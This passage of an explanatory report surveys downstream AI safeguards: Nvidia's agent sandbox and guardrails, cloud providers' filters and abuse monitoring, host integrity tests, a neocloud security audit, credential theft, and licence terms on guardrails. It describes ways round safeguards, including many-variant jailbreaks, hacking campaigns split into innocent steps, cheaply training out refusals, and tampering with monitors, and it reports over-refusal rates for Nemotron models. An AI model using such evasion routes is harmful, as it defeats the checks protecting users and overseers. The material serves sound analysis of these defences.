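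That warning is engineering advice, so a company can build only the first phase, or leave out human review because it slows people down, without breaking any rule or losing its servers. Nvidia's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* describes the design as a "reference pattern" that a company's own technical teams configure and manage.

In October 2026 Nvidia announced a larger blueprint, the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which ties the software more closely to its products. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) lists Nvidia's Rubin systems for running models, its Vera processors for running the agents and BlueField for Sentry. A customer who follows the whole blueprint buys all three, but the sandbox alone doesn't require them, because OpenShell also works on Arm and Intel processors.

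### Who copies the designs, and who uses the tools

Nvidia's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation* adapts the agent workspace to Red Hat's platform for running business software. In June 2026 Nvidia announced that Red Hat and Canonical, which both distribute versions of the Linux operating system, were integrating OpenShell. Gibson says the October blueprint can run on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure.

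Red Hat also includes NeMo Guardrails in OpenShift AI, its product for running models. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains that customers need no separate subscription from Nvidia. This is probably the best evidence that the guardrails have spread, because companies that chose Red Hat for other reasons now have access to them, though they may not turn them on.

The evidence of actual use is much weaker. Mascellino reports that more than 100 organizations, including Anthropic, Microsoft and SAP, are working with the platform that combines OpenShell and Sentry. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia said that IBM, Palantir, ServiceNow and others had adopted OpenShell. "Adopted" could mean that a company runs all its agents in the sandbox or that one team is trying it out. A partner list also doesn't show how strict the partners' policies are, and an OpenShell policy that permits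 every destination would protect very little.

There is no good public measure of how many deployed chatbots or agents have these protections turned on. Nvidia would struggle to provide one because customers can download the tools for free and don't have to report how they use them.

### What the other vendors offer

Nvidia's rivals package less safety software with their chips. AMD's ROCm and Google's programming tools for TPUs help developers run models efficiently but don't screen model outputs. Google publishes safety classifiers, such as ShieldGemma, as a model developer, separately from its TPU software. Intel helped start the Open Platform for Enterprise AI, an open-source project whose components include guardrails.

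In 2025, Huawei announced a version of DeepSeek's R1 model with extra safety training, made with Zhejiang University and trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. One aim was to stop the model from discussing politically sensitive topics. A vendor that sets the default protections decides what counts as harmful, and a customer in another country may disagree.

The choice of chip matters less than this comparison suggests, because open tools can run on other vendors' hardware. NeMo Guardrails works with any model, so a retailer with AMD chips could use it. Nvidia's new classifier is harder to move because its model card lists Nvidia chips as the compatible hardware, although its open weights should let engineers adapt it to other chips.

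### Nvidia's rules for its own models

Nvidia also develops a family of open-weight models called Nemotron, so it has to decide which models are safe to release. Under its policy, the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Nvidia is to evaluate what a model can do, what it is for and how independently it acts, and to study it more closely as the estimated risk rises. The hazards covered include cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The company's main chance to prevent harm from an open-weight model comes before release. If a model shows frontier capabilities at that stage, Nvidia intends at first to restrict its weights to essential staff.

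In October 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft each published guidance on the risks companies take on when they deploy open-weight models. In December Nvidia also published Model Risk Bench, a framework for assessing those risks. These documents deal with a customer's decision to use a model, while the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* covers Nvidia's decision to release one.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives some idea of how much safety customers get from the model itself. Scale, a data company that works with Nvidia, tested whether Nemotron 3.5 Bolt would profile people by guessed traits, for example by flagging job candidates who were probably foreign-born. The model refused only 8% of such requests. After extra training, which used about $186 of computing, it refused 59% and still completed 99.8% of similar but lawful tasks.

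For a second model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Scale used 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resembled them. When the model reasoned before answering, extra training lowered its risk score from 25.8 to 15.3, but its over-refusal score, measured on the harmless prompts, rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. With reasoning turned off, the training lowered the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, which is still worse than the original model's score with reasoning on. The retailer might turn reasoning off to save money without realizing that this also makes the model less safe.

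Scale did the training and wrote the profiling test itself, so its results need an outside check. But if the low cost is typical, developers seem to have little reason to leave such gaps in a model. The low cost may also make it easier to train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

### Do defaults matter if customers can remove them?

People often keep the settings they are given. Many more employees save for a pension when their employer enrolls them automatically than when they have to sign up, even though they can opt out. The furniture retailer probably has no AI security specialist, so it might likewise keep whatever came with the system. If that includes a tool-use check and a short list of permitted destinations, its chatbot will be safer than one its engineers assembled in a hurry.

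OpenShell benefits from this tendency because it denies access unless a policy permits it. If the retailer forgets to list a service, the agent cannot reach it and someone soon complains, whereas if a system permits everything by default and the retailer forgets to forbid something, nobody may notice until the retailer has lost its customer list. NeMo Guardrails lacks this advantage because it runs only the checks a developer configures.

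The pension comparison is limited because an engineer who removes a guardrail may get a faster chatbot, a smaller bill and fewer complaints about blocked receipts, whereas a worker who leaves a pension plan makes an effort for an uncertain benefit. Strict defaults could even backfire if false alarms lead customers to switch the whole system off. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies keep the guardrails that come with their AI software, so any estimate of how much the defaults matter is a guess.

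Default safety features can help companies that want to avoid dangerous advice, leaked records and mistaken refunds, but they do almost nothing about deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to cause harm can delete the software. Fraudsters who run an open-weight model on a private server will not install NeMo Guardrails, and a license that forbids removing guardrails would not deter them.

How easily a customer can remove a safeguard also depends on who controls the machine. If the retailer owns the server, it can uninstall OpenShell and leave out Sentry. If it rents the machine, the cloud provider could run Sentry on a network processor that the retailer can't access, and the retailer would have to move to another cloud to avoid it.

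## What safeguards do clouds apply to the models they host?

When the furniture retailer uses a managed model service, the cloud provider runs the model and can apply safeguards that the retailer cannot uninstall. Such services include Microsoft's Foundry, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. All three offer filters, which block single messages, and carry out abuse monitoring to find customers who misuse the service. They differ in which safeguards they turn on by default and which customers can opt out.

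### Which filters are on by default

Microsoft has the strictest defaults. Its filter grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. According to Microsoft, the default settings block prompts and answers graded medium or above for text models, and anything graded low or above for image generators. They also check prompts for jailbreaks and answers for copyrighted text and code. When a message reaches the threshold, the request fails and the customer's software gets an error that names the category. The filter covers nearly all the models that Microsoft sells through Azure, with exceptions such as speech recognition.

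Any customer can raise or lower the thresholds of Microsoft's filter, but turning it off requires Microsoft's approval. Microsoft accepts applications only from "managed customers", in practice larger ones with their own account team. Any customer can switch off the jailbreak check.

Customers can also weaken the filter by accident. Microsoft's overview labels the low threshold "least restrictive", but by the definition beside it, that setting blocks the most. An engineer who trusted the label would loosen the filter while trying to tighten it. The retailer could also lose protections by giving its refund agent its own guardrail, because that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. It would also have to add a check on refund requests, a feature Microsoft currently offers as a preview.

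Google leaves most safety filtering decisions to the customer. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, all of which are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Customers cannot adjust the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data. The adjustable filters score each answer on how likely it is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. Thresholds set through Google's API use both scores by default. Thresholds set in the web console use only the likelihood score, so they can let through an answer with a small chance of causing severe harm.

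The adjustable filters also check only the model's answers. Google sells a separate product, Model Armor, to detect jailbreaks in the prompt. Without these extras, safety depends mainly on the model's own training. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* recommends the default settings for "workflows where no malicious input is expected", which rules out a public chatbot that can pay out refunds.

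Amazon's filters take effect only after the customer sets them up. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how the customer chooses categories and filter strengths, adds forbidden topics or words, and attaches the resulting guardrail to its requests. The guardrail can also mask personal data and check whether an answer agrees with a source document, such as the retailer's refund policy. However, Amazon automatically checks images for child sexual abuse material and may report what it finds to the American clearinghouse for such cases.

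So with default settings, the same retailer would get a working harm filter from Microsoft, a very narrow one from Google and almost none from Amazon. The difference matters more if the retailer picks an open-weight model that doesn't reliably refuse dangerous requests. None of the defaults would do much to prevent a mistaken refund. Microsoft's filter might also miss a friendly but dangerous answer about mixing two cleaning products, because its four categories cover only hate, sex, violence and self-harm.

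### How clouds look for abuse

Filters check each message separately, so cloud providers also use abuse monitoring to try to identify customers, or their users, who repeatedly send messages that break the rules.

Microsoft describes its process for most of the models it sells in stages:

1. Software looks for signs of misuse, such as harmful content that keeps recurring.
2. If it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review.
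3. Other AI models review the sample, normally without storing it.
4. Microsoft employees read flagged material if necessary. They need a manager's approval each time, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area they must be located there.
5. If the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft can slow down or suspend the customer's access.

Google and Amazon follow a similar sequence but store different data. Their rules also vary by model, and they monitor the most capable models most closely.

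| Service and models | What the cloud stores for monitoring | For how long | Can cloud staff read it? | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, most models it sells | Prompts and answers selected for human review | Not stated | Yes, if flagged | Approved managed customers |
| Amazon, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | Automated checks | Eligible customers, on request |
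| Amazon, Claude Fable 5 and later versions | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Yes, if flagged | Eligible companies, through December 31, 2026 |
| Google, ordinary Gemini models | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | Yes | Customers with a Master Agreement |
| Google, "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Yes, if flagged | Projects that the developer approves |

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores nothing to detect abuse of older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, and its storage rule for OpenAI's models excludes the open-weight ones. Excluding open-weight models makes some sense, because users who don't want to be monitored can run them elsewhere. But it also means that Amazon keeps the least evidence about models whose developers can't monitor them either.

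Google Cloud applies its "Advanced AI" rules to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. An earlier version of the rules listed only Claude models. Someone with the authority to bind their company must accept an addendum once for each project before the project can use any of these models.

Google has also created a category for its own most sensitive models. It currently contains only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), whose name suggests that it refuses fewer questions about hacking. Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days in the customer's own environment. Its staff may read flagged prompts from customers on Google's standard online terms, but by default they may not read those from customers with a Master Agreement, which Google negotiates with large organizations.

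### Why the strongest models come with stricter rules

The pressure for more storage has come from a model developer, Anthropic, which on June 9, 2026 began requiring 30 days of message storage for its Mythos-class models on every cloud that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. Someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, or divide a hacking campaign into steps that each look innocent. A system that deletes each message after checking it would miss both attacks.

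Many Bedrock customers objected that, at first, they could use Claude Fable 5 only if they let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. They had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with Amazon. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German practitioner who called this a "deal breaker" and another user who could not legally share health records without a further contract. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that Microsoft limited its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the storage rule.

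According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now stores the data and its own staff carry out any human review, while Anthropic receives nothing. Customers must still explicitly agree to this before Bedrock accepts their requests to the model. Those who refuse can use an older Claude model without any storage, which gives privacy-minded customers a reason to stay with less capable models.

The arrangement on Google's cloud is less clear. Google Cloud tells customers they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic tells them the stored data stays with Google. Anthropic has a larger role on Microsoft's cloud because it runs the Claude service there. According to *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's safety systems flag content for the company to review, even when the model runs on Azure's machines. For other models that Microsoft hosts and serves on request,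 Microsoft promises not to share prompts or answers with the developer. The retailer's choice of model therefore determines which company may read its customers' messages.

Both leading developers are now trying to monitor customers without holding their data. In August 2026, OpenAI began testing a system that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The messages stay on machines the customer controls, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys the customer controls.

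Anthropic announced its own version in September. Under the plan in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, records can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's own keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until this is ready, eligible companies can use Fable 5 with no storage, an exemption that ends on December 31, 2026, according to Amazon's documentation.

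This would work well when a bank's employee misbehaves or someone steals its access key, because the bank wants to know, but badly if the customer itself were the culprit, since it would receive the warning. Anthropic presumably expects that large regulated companies will rarely be the culprits. It worked on the plan with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, but its announcement doesn't say how much misuse the stored data has revealed, so outsiders can't judge how much the exemption reduces safety.

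### Who escapes the monitoring

Exemptions from prompt logging and human review go mostly to big customers. Google's Master Agreement customers are exempt from prompt logging for ordinary models without having to apply. Microsoft's managed customers can apply to have human review removed. Automated checks may continue, and Microsoft may ask a customer to restore human review if those checks find serious abuse. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

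There are good reasons for this. A hospital or law firm may break the law if it lets a stranger read its records. A large company also has a known address, a legal department and a lot to lose, so it is less likely to use a chatbot for fraud than someone who just opened an account with a stolen card.

But an exemption based on a large company's reputation doesn't account for who is actually using the model. The company may offer a chatbot to millions of people, and the cloud may know nothing about any of them. Its credentials are also more valuable to a thief because heavy use attracts less attention on a big account. Anthropic mentions the theft of business customers' credentials as one reason it wants to monitor traffic.

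### Getting a model into the catalog

Cloud providers also decide which models to offer. Microsoft treats a model as software, so its security staff look for the faults that any unfamiliar program might have. It scans its most prominent models for malware, known vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and signs of tampering before adding them to the catalog. For a few, such as DeepSeek's R1, it has also had specialists examine the code and attack the system.

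These scans protect the cloud and its customers from malicious files, but they reveal little about whether a model will give dangerous answers. When a customer fine-tunes a model on Microsoft's service, Microsoft tests the new version for harmful responses and records only whether the customer may deploy it. This could stop a customer from deploying a model they have trained to stop refusing harmful requests, if the test covers the right requests. But the customer could avoid the test by training the model on rented machines instead.

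Safeguards can also vary between models in the same cloud catalog. Microsoft says content filtering isn't available for certain types of models that it serves on request. On Google's cloud, the filter for child sexual abuse material examines images that users send to Claude but not Claude's responses, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. A retailer that switches models within the same cloud may therefore lose a safeguard it relied on.

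### When customers must explain themselves

Most customers can start using most models without telling anyone why. Clouds ask about purpose mainly in these situations:

- **Access to some developers' models.** When Amazon dropped its general access requests in 2025, first-time users of Anthropic's models still had to fill in a short form about their intended use.
- **Sensitive uses.** AWS warns that developers restrict uses such as facial recognition, surveillance and predictive policing. Some of these are forbidden outright, while others need the developer's approval.
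- **Weaker safeguards.** A Microsoft customer must apply before it can switch off harm filters or human review. Anthropic runs a verification program, also available through Google's cloud, for customers who want to use certain Claude models for cybersecurity work.
- **Suspicion.** If Amazon's monitoring finds a possible violation, Amazon may email the account holder to ask what is going on, and can suspend the account if nobody answers.

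A customer can easily satisfy the first of these with a false answer. The third is probably more useful, because the customer is asking for something specific and the cloud or developer can demand evidence, such as proof that the applicant is a security firm. The fourth could take a small retailer's chatbot offline over a message the retailer never saw, because it may have registered with an email address that nobody reads.

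### Renting machines, or using an independent host

Most of this disappears when the retailer rents machines and installs an open-weight model itself, because the cloud does not normally see the messages.

Amazon makes an exception for one of its own products. Its Nova Forge program lets customers build custom versions of Amazon's Nova models and run them on SageMaker, a service for deploying their own models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that classifiers check this traffic for harmful content and that no human can read it. So a cloud can monitor a customized model outside its main catalog if it makes monitoring a condition of using the model, but it can't impose that condition on someone who downloads a model from the internet.

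Independent firms such as Together AI, which run open-weight models and sell access to them, fall between these two arrangements. The retailer sends requests just as it would to Bedrock, and the host can read and filter messages. But the developer of an open-weight model has much less power over the host than Anthropic has over Amazon. Anthropic could make storage a condition of offering Fable 5, whereas a host that has downloaded published weights already has everything it needs to serve them. The host's safeguards depend mainly on its own policies, its customers' demands and the law.

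Customers also have to trust that the host is running the model it advertises. For example, a host can save money by storing the weights less precisely, which may change the answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to 31 commercial services that offered one of four Llama models from Meta. They collected about ten answers per prompt and tested statistically whether the answers could have come from the weights Meta published. For 11 of the 31 services, the answers followed a measurably different pattern.

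The results mean that a developer's safety tests may not apply exactly to the version a customer receives. They don't show that the 11 services were less safe, because some of the changes may have been harmless. The test can also miss real changes, and its median detection rate was 77% in trials with deliberately altered models. An auditor could use the same design with dangerous prompts and compare how often each host's version refuses.

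### Can one customer break into another's machine?

A guardrail is of little use if another customer of the same cloud can read the chatbot's messages or change its answers. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested how well AI clouds keep their customers apart. Between April and July 2026, they and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates these clouds, examined 32 clusters from 25 providers. They looked only for publicly known faults, some more than three years old.

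At some providers, testers could see information about other customers, escape the isolated environment meant to contain them, or read other customers' data. One provider's monitoring dashboard used an access key that opened the records of every customer, including banks, telecom companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The records included chip usage and project names. On another cluster, the testers could list 532 machines and connections, including some belonging to other customers.

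In the worst case, the provider's software was more than two years out of date, and its customers shared parts of the control system that should have been separate. Within an afternoon, the testers built a working attack that let one customer run programs in another's area. They tried it only between two of their own accounts, but the system's other customers included a well-known independent host that sold access to open-weight models.

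Anyone who used that host was exposed too, including people who didn't know it ran on that cloud. An intruder could have read their prompts and might have been able to rewrite the answers. A rewritten answer from the retailer's chatbot could include an instruction to refund every order, and a coding agent might run a harmful command on its owner's computer. The model's refusals and the host's filters would not prevent this, because the intruder would change the answer after both had been applied.

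Nvidia's Sentry monitors agents from BlueField, a separate network processor. By default, BlueField trusts whoever administers the main computer, who is often the customer in a cloud that rents out whole machines. On at least one machine, the testers found an open path from the customer's side to the processor. If a cloud leaves this path open, a customer could probably interfere with Sentry, and any changes might remain when the machine passes to somebody else. The cloud can close the path by choosing Nvidia's stricter mode.

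Nanos and colleagues told every affected provider about the faults and gave each 90 days before publication. All confirmed a fix or let the testers verify one, although some responded only after SemiAnalysis had alerted their customers and investors. The provider that exposed the intelligence agency's records fixed the fault within a week. The report shows that a cloud can sell to banks and governments without installing updates that have been available for years, but it gives no failure rate for the 25 providers, so readers can't tell how common the serious faults are.

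Large clouds can also run outdated software. Microsoft's Azure passed most of the version checks but ran an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum in one of the environments tested. Large clouds do have more people looking for faults, since Microsoft and Google pay outsiders six-figure sums for the most serious discoveries. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one smaller AI cloud, Together, that pays for such reports.

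The leading AI developers protect themselves by renting whole machines and limiting what the cloud's staff can do on them. The retailer has neither the money nor the expertise for that. It can ask a hosting company which supplier's machines it runs on and how that supplier keeps its customers separate, but it would have trouble checking the answers.

### When thieves run models on someone else's account

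A thief who has a cloud customer's password or access key can run AI models on the customer's account without breaking into the cloud itself. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking". The thief uses expensive models for free or resells the access, and the victim gets the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2, describes fraudulent cloud bills that ran into the hundreds of thousands and demand for AI model credentials on underground markets.

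Besides the bill, the victim gets their name attached to every scam message or illegal image, because the thief looks like the victim to the cloud provider. If the victim had permission to turn off filters or human review, the thief may be able to use it too. If the provider suspends the account, the victim's own chatbot stops working.

In December 2024, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit filed a lawsuit in Virginia against a group of ten people it could not yet name. According to Microsoft, the group, which it calls Storm-2139, used stolen customer credentials to reach AI services, including OpenAI models on Azure, then sold the access along with instructions for producing harmful material, such as sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that the court had allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February, it named four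 alleged developers of the group's tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft also revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards.

A lawsuit is slow and expensive, and it helps only after the damage is done. Customers can limit the damage earlier by replacing keys regularly, giving each key as little access as possible, and setting alerts for unusual spending. The cloud provider is better placed to notice a change in behavior, such as a furniture retailer's account starting to produce thousands of images at night. But billing records would show only the jump in volume. A person or program has to examine the images to find out that they are abusive, and customers with the strictest privacy exemptions have asked the provider not to do that.

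## What do licences and terms of service forbid?

A cloud provider's contract with a customer determines whether it may cut the customer off for fraud, how quickly, and who pays for the damage. When the furniture retailer opens a cloud account, it accepts a main agreement, an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses, and usually extra terms for AI services. If it downloads Nvidia's software or models, it also accepts Nvidia's licences. Very large customers can negotiate their own terms instead of accepting these standard published ones.

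### What the clouds ban

AWS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) applies to everything AWS sells and predates ChatGPT. It bans six things: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computers and networks, and spam. None of the bans mentions AI, but they still cover a lot of AI misuse, because a scam is fraud even if a chatbot writes the message.

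The six bans don't cover carelessness. A retailer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice about cleaning products hasn't committed fraud or encouraged violence. Someone who rents machines and trains an open-weight model to stop refusing requests doesn't seem to break any of the bans either, until they use the model for something forbidden.

AWS has stricter rules for its AI services. Its *Responsible AI Policy* (2025) forbids intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking, imitating a person's voice or likeness without consent, harassment, and letting a weapon perform a lethal function without human authorization or control. It also forbids customers from deliberately bypassing safety filters. The rules also cover other developers' models that AWS provides as a service. They would apply to a chatbot on Bedrock, but apparently not to one that the retailer installs on an ordinary rented machine.

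Google Cloud's general policy is similar and has nine bans, several of which protect Google's own systems. For generative AI, Google Cloud's service terms add the bans in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Among other things, customers may not use the models to produce malware, pornography or instructions for making illegal drugs. Google may make exceptions for scientific, educational or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

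The service terms also forbid clinical use and use in any website or app "likely to be accessed by individuals under the age of 18". The retailer could break the age rule without noticing if teenagers shop for desks on its site.

Model developers often write longer lists. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared the policies of 30 developers in 2024. Stability AI, which makes image generators, had more than 45 itemized bans. Eight of the 30 developers prohibited legal, medical or financial advice, and several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, prohibited political campaigning. A developer can be this specific because it knows roughly what people do with its model, whereas AWS's general list also has to apply to web hosting and payroll software. A retailer that uses another company's model through a cloud may have to follow both the developer's rules and the cloud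 provider's, because AWS and Google both allow separate terms for such models.

### Who answers for the chatbot's users

A shopper who misuses the retailer's chatbot has no contract with AWS, so AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) makes the retailer responsible for its users' compliance with the rules. If the retailer learns that a user has caused a violation, it must immediately suspend that user's access. Google's customers must likewise not "allow" their users to do anything on the forbidden list. It would be sensible for the retailer to copy the bans into its own terms of use, since it may need grounds for banning a shopper, but neither clause requires this.

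The retailer is also responsible for everything that happens under its AWS account, even without its permission, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. So if a thief uses a stolen access key to run a scam, the retailer can be in breach of contract.

Google says its customers are "solely responsible" for what an AI agent does, which systems it can reach and how closely anyone supervises it. They are also solely responsible for using, changing or switching off the safety filters.

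These clauses matter most when somebody sues. If a fraud victim sued AWS over the retailer's chatbot, the retailer would have to defend AWS and cover its losses. For most other claims, the agreement caps what either side can owe the other at the fees the retailer paid for the services involved over the previous 12 months. That cap doesn't apply to the retailer's duty to cover claims against AWS, so the retailer has a good reason to supervise its chatbot.

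The duty to suspend a user creates a weaker incentive because it begins only when the retailer becomes aware of a violation, and a retailer that never reads its chat logs will rarely learn of one.

### How quickly a cloud can act

AWS's right to suspend customers is probably the most useful clause in the agreement for downstream safety. AWS can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone, or could expose AWS or a third party to liability. It doesn't need to show that the customer did something on the forbidden list. AWS could therefore probably suspend the retailer over a chatbot that keeps giving dangerous advice, even though none of the six bans covers it.

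Ending the contract takes longer in most cases. AWS can end it for any reason with 30 days' notice, or for a serious breach that the customer hasn't fixed within 30 days. It can terminate immediately if the problem that justified a suspension can't be fixed, or to comply with the law or a government request. It can also terminate immediately if a partner that supplies technology for the service ends or changes the arrangement. A model developer might count as such a partner, in which case AWS could end customers' contracts if the developer withdrew its model.

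AWS gives customers that leave voluntarily 30 days to retrieve their data, but it doesn't promise this to customers it terminates for cause, so a small retailer terminated for cause could lose its order records. If AWS suspends the retailer by mistake, the agreement rules out compensation for lost profits.

When AWS decides whether a customer has broken the acceptable use policy, it may consider how able and willing the customer is to comply, including what processes the customer has for preventing and removing prohibited content. A retailer with a working guardrail and somebody who answers complaints would be in a better position. This is the nearest AWS's general terms come to rewarding safeguards on rented machines.

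Google's service terms allow it to suspend AI customers immediately if it suspects them of building a competing product, using a model's output to imitate or replace a Google model, reverse-engineering the service, or offering generative AI to under-18s. The first three restrictions mainly protect Google's business. Other violations, such as fraud, fall under the suspension and termination rules in the customer's main agreement.

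| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Bans for all services | Six, none about AI | Nine, which also apply to AI agents |
| Some extra bans for AI services | Deception, impersonation, evading filters, lethal weapons without human control | Malware, pornography, clinical uses, services likely to attract under-18s |
| Human oversight | Required for consequential decisions | Required for harmful automated decisions in fields such as hiring |
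| Customer's own users | Customer answers for them and must suspend known violators | Customer must not allow them to break the rules |
| Suspension | Immediately upon notice, on broad grounds | Immediately on suspicion of four breaches, otherwise under the main agreement |
| Termination | 30 days' notice for any reason, immediately in some cases | Same as for suspension |

### What changed in Google Cloud's policy

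Google has revised its acceptable use policy at least three times since the summer of 2025. Google Cloud's July 1, 2025 version had eight bans and didn't mention AI agents or any penalty.

The biggest revision came with Google Cloud's version of October 13, 2025. Google named customers' end users alongside other third parties and warned that violations could lead to suspension or termination. It also added a ninth ban, on testing or reverse-engineering its services to find "limitations or vulnerabilities" or to evade filters, unless the customer's agreement expressly allows it. The February 9, 2026 version only extended some rules for office software to another product.

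The current version adds the clause on AI agents. The clause bans nothing new, but it prevents customers from arguing that the rules don't apply when an agent acts by itself. Google has also added a section on Google Maps that forbids helping anyone use weapons unlawfully. That ban applies only to Maps customers, who already had their own acceptable use policy, so it does not restrict AI models on Google's cloud in general.

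The ninth ban could discourage safety testing. If the retailer used Nvidia's scanner, garak, to look for weaknesses in a Gemini chatbot, it would be testing Google's service to find vulnerabilities. Google's service terms let customers run benchmark tests but not let a third party run them, and it isn't clear that a safety scan counts as a benchmark. Google is unlikely to punish a retailer for checking its own chatbot, but an outside auditor who published embarrassing results would be at greater risk.

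Klyman cites research that found no comprehensive exemption for researchers in the policies of any of seven major developers, either. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one.

### Nvidia's licenses and the guardrail clause

Nvidia sets mild conditions on the use of its enterprise software. Its *Software License Agreement* (2026) requires customers to follow its *Trustworthy AI* (2024) terms. In those terms, Nvidia encourages customers to reduce bias and harm and to tell users about a product's limitations, but it prohibits only unlawful uses, such as illegal surveillance. A customer that ignores the encouragement, or that carries out surveillance in a country where it is legal, has probably not broken the license.

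Some of Nvidia's development tools have no such conditions. According to Nvidia's *Governing Terms*, the source code of its NeMo Platform is available under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the code for. Nvidia warns that packaged software and model weights may have other terms.

Nvidia adopted a stricter rule for its open-weight models and later dropped it. Its *Open Model License Agreement* of June 2024 prohibited unlawful uses but didn't mention guardrails. By April 2025, according to a copy of the licence from that month, anyone who disabled or weakened a model's safety guardrail automatically lost the right to use the model. Nvidia didn't have to give a warning or a chance to fix the problem. Read literally, the clause would also have applied to a retailer that replaced Nvidia's guardrail with a better one.

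Nvidia's *Open Model License Agreement* of October 2025 let users remove a guardrail if they had a "substantially similar" one appropriate to their purpose. Less than six months later, Nvidia released a successor, the *Open Model Agreement* (2026), without the guardrail clause or the Trustworthy AI terms.

| Version | If the user removes a guardrail | Ban on unlawful uses | Can Nvidia update the terms to comply with new laws? |
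|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | No penalty | Yes | Yes |
| April 2025 | License ends automatically | Yes, through the Trustworthy AI terms | Yes |
| October 2025 | License ends unless there is a similar guardrail | Yes, through the Trustworthy AI terms | Yes |
| April 2026 | No penalty | Only for export, trade and sanctions laws | No such right |

Models that Nvidia released under the older licenses may still carry the clause, and Nvidia's separate *Community Model License* also forbids bypassing guardrails. Nvidia had already introduced another license for its Nemotron models in December 2025. In *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, Reddit user u/__JockY__ reported that Nvidia had switched one model to that license and posted an AI-written comparison that found no guardrail clause. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, but the April 2026 text shows the same change.

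The Reddit post also suggests why Nvidia might have dropped the clause. It welcomed the end of "rug-pull clauses", terms that could take a model away from people who had already built on it. Developers who dislike such terms can easily choose another company's open-weight model. Nvidia now also uses the new agreement for some other companies' models, including GLM-5.3 Flash, which, judging by its name, belongs to the same family as the model that built the cheap attacks on Firefox.

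The clause would hardly have deterred a fraudster with a private server. Klyman noted in 2024 that no court had tested whether the use restrictions in one well-known family of AI licenses were enforceable. But Klyman argued that such restrictions can deter people even without enforcement, since most companies and users aren't trying to cause harm and may follow a clear rule.

The clause would have been most useful against a company that openly sold a version of an Nvidia model without its refusals, because Nvidia could have found that company and told it to stop. Even then, there would have been a dispute about whether refusals trained into a model count as a "guardrail", since the license didn't settle that question.

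The other change in the 2026 agreement may matter more in the long run. The new license is irrevocable, and Nvidia no longer reserves the right to update it when the law changes. Under the older versions, if a government had required guardrails on open-weight models, Nvidia could have told existing users to accept new terms or stop using the model. Users now lose the license if they file a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, but not if they commit fraud with it.

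### How far a license reaches

A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. A cloud provider that buys a server with Nvidia chips owns the hardware and can use it without further permission, but it also needs Nvidia's drivers and programming libraries. Installing software copies it, and copyright law lets its owner set conditions on copying. So Nvidia can attach conditions to the software the chips need, and the provider has to accept them.

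Next, the cloud provider rents the machine to the retailer. If the retailer installs Nvidia's software itself, it accepts Nvidia's license too. If the cloud provider has already installed everything, the retailer may have agreed only to the cloud provider's terms. If the retailer uses a managed model service, it copies none of Nvidia's software. The shopper who talks to the chatbot may never learn that Nvidia made the chips.

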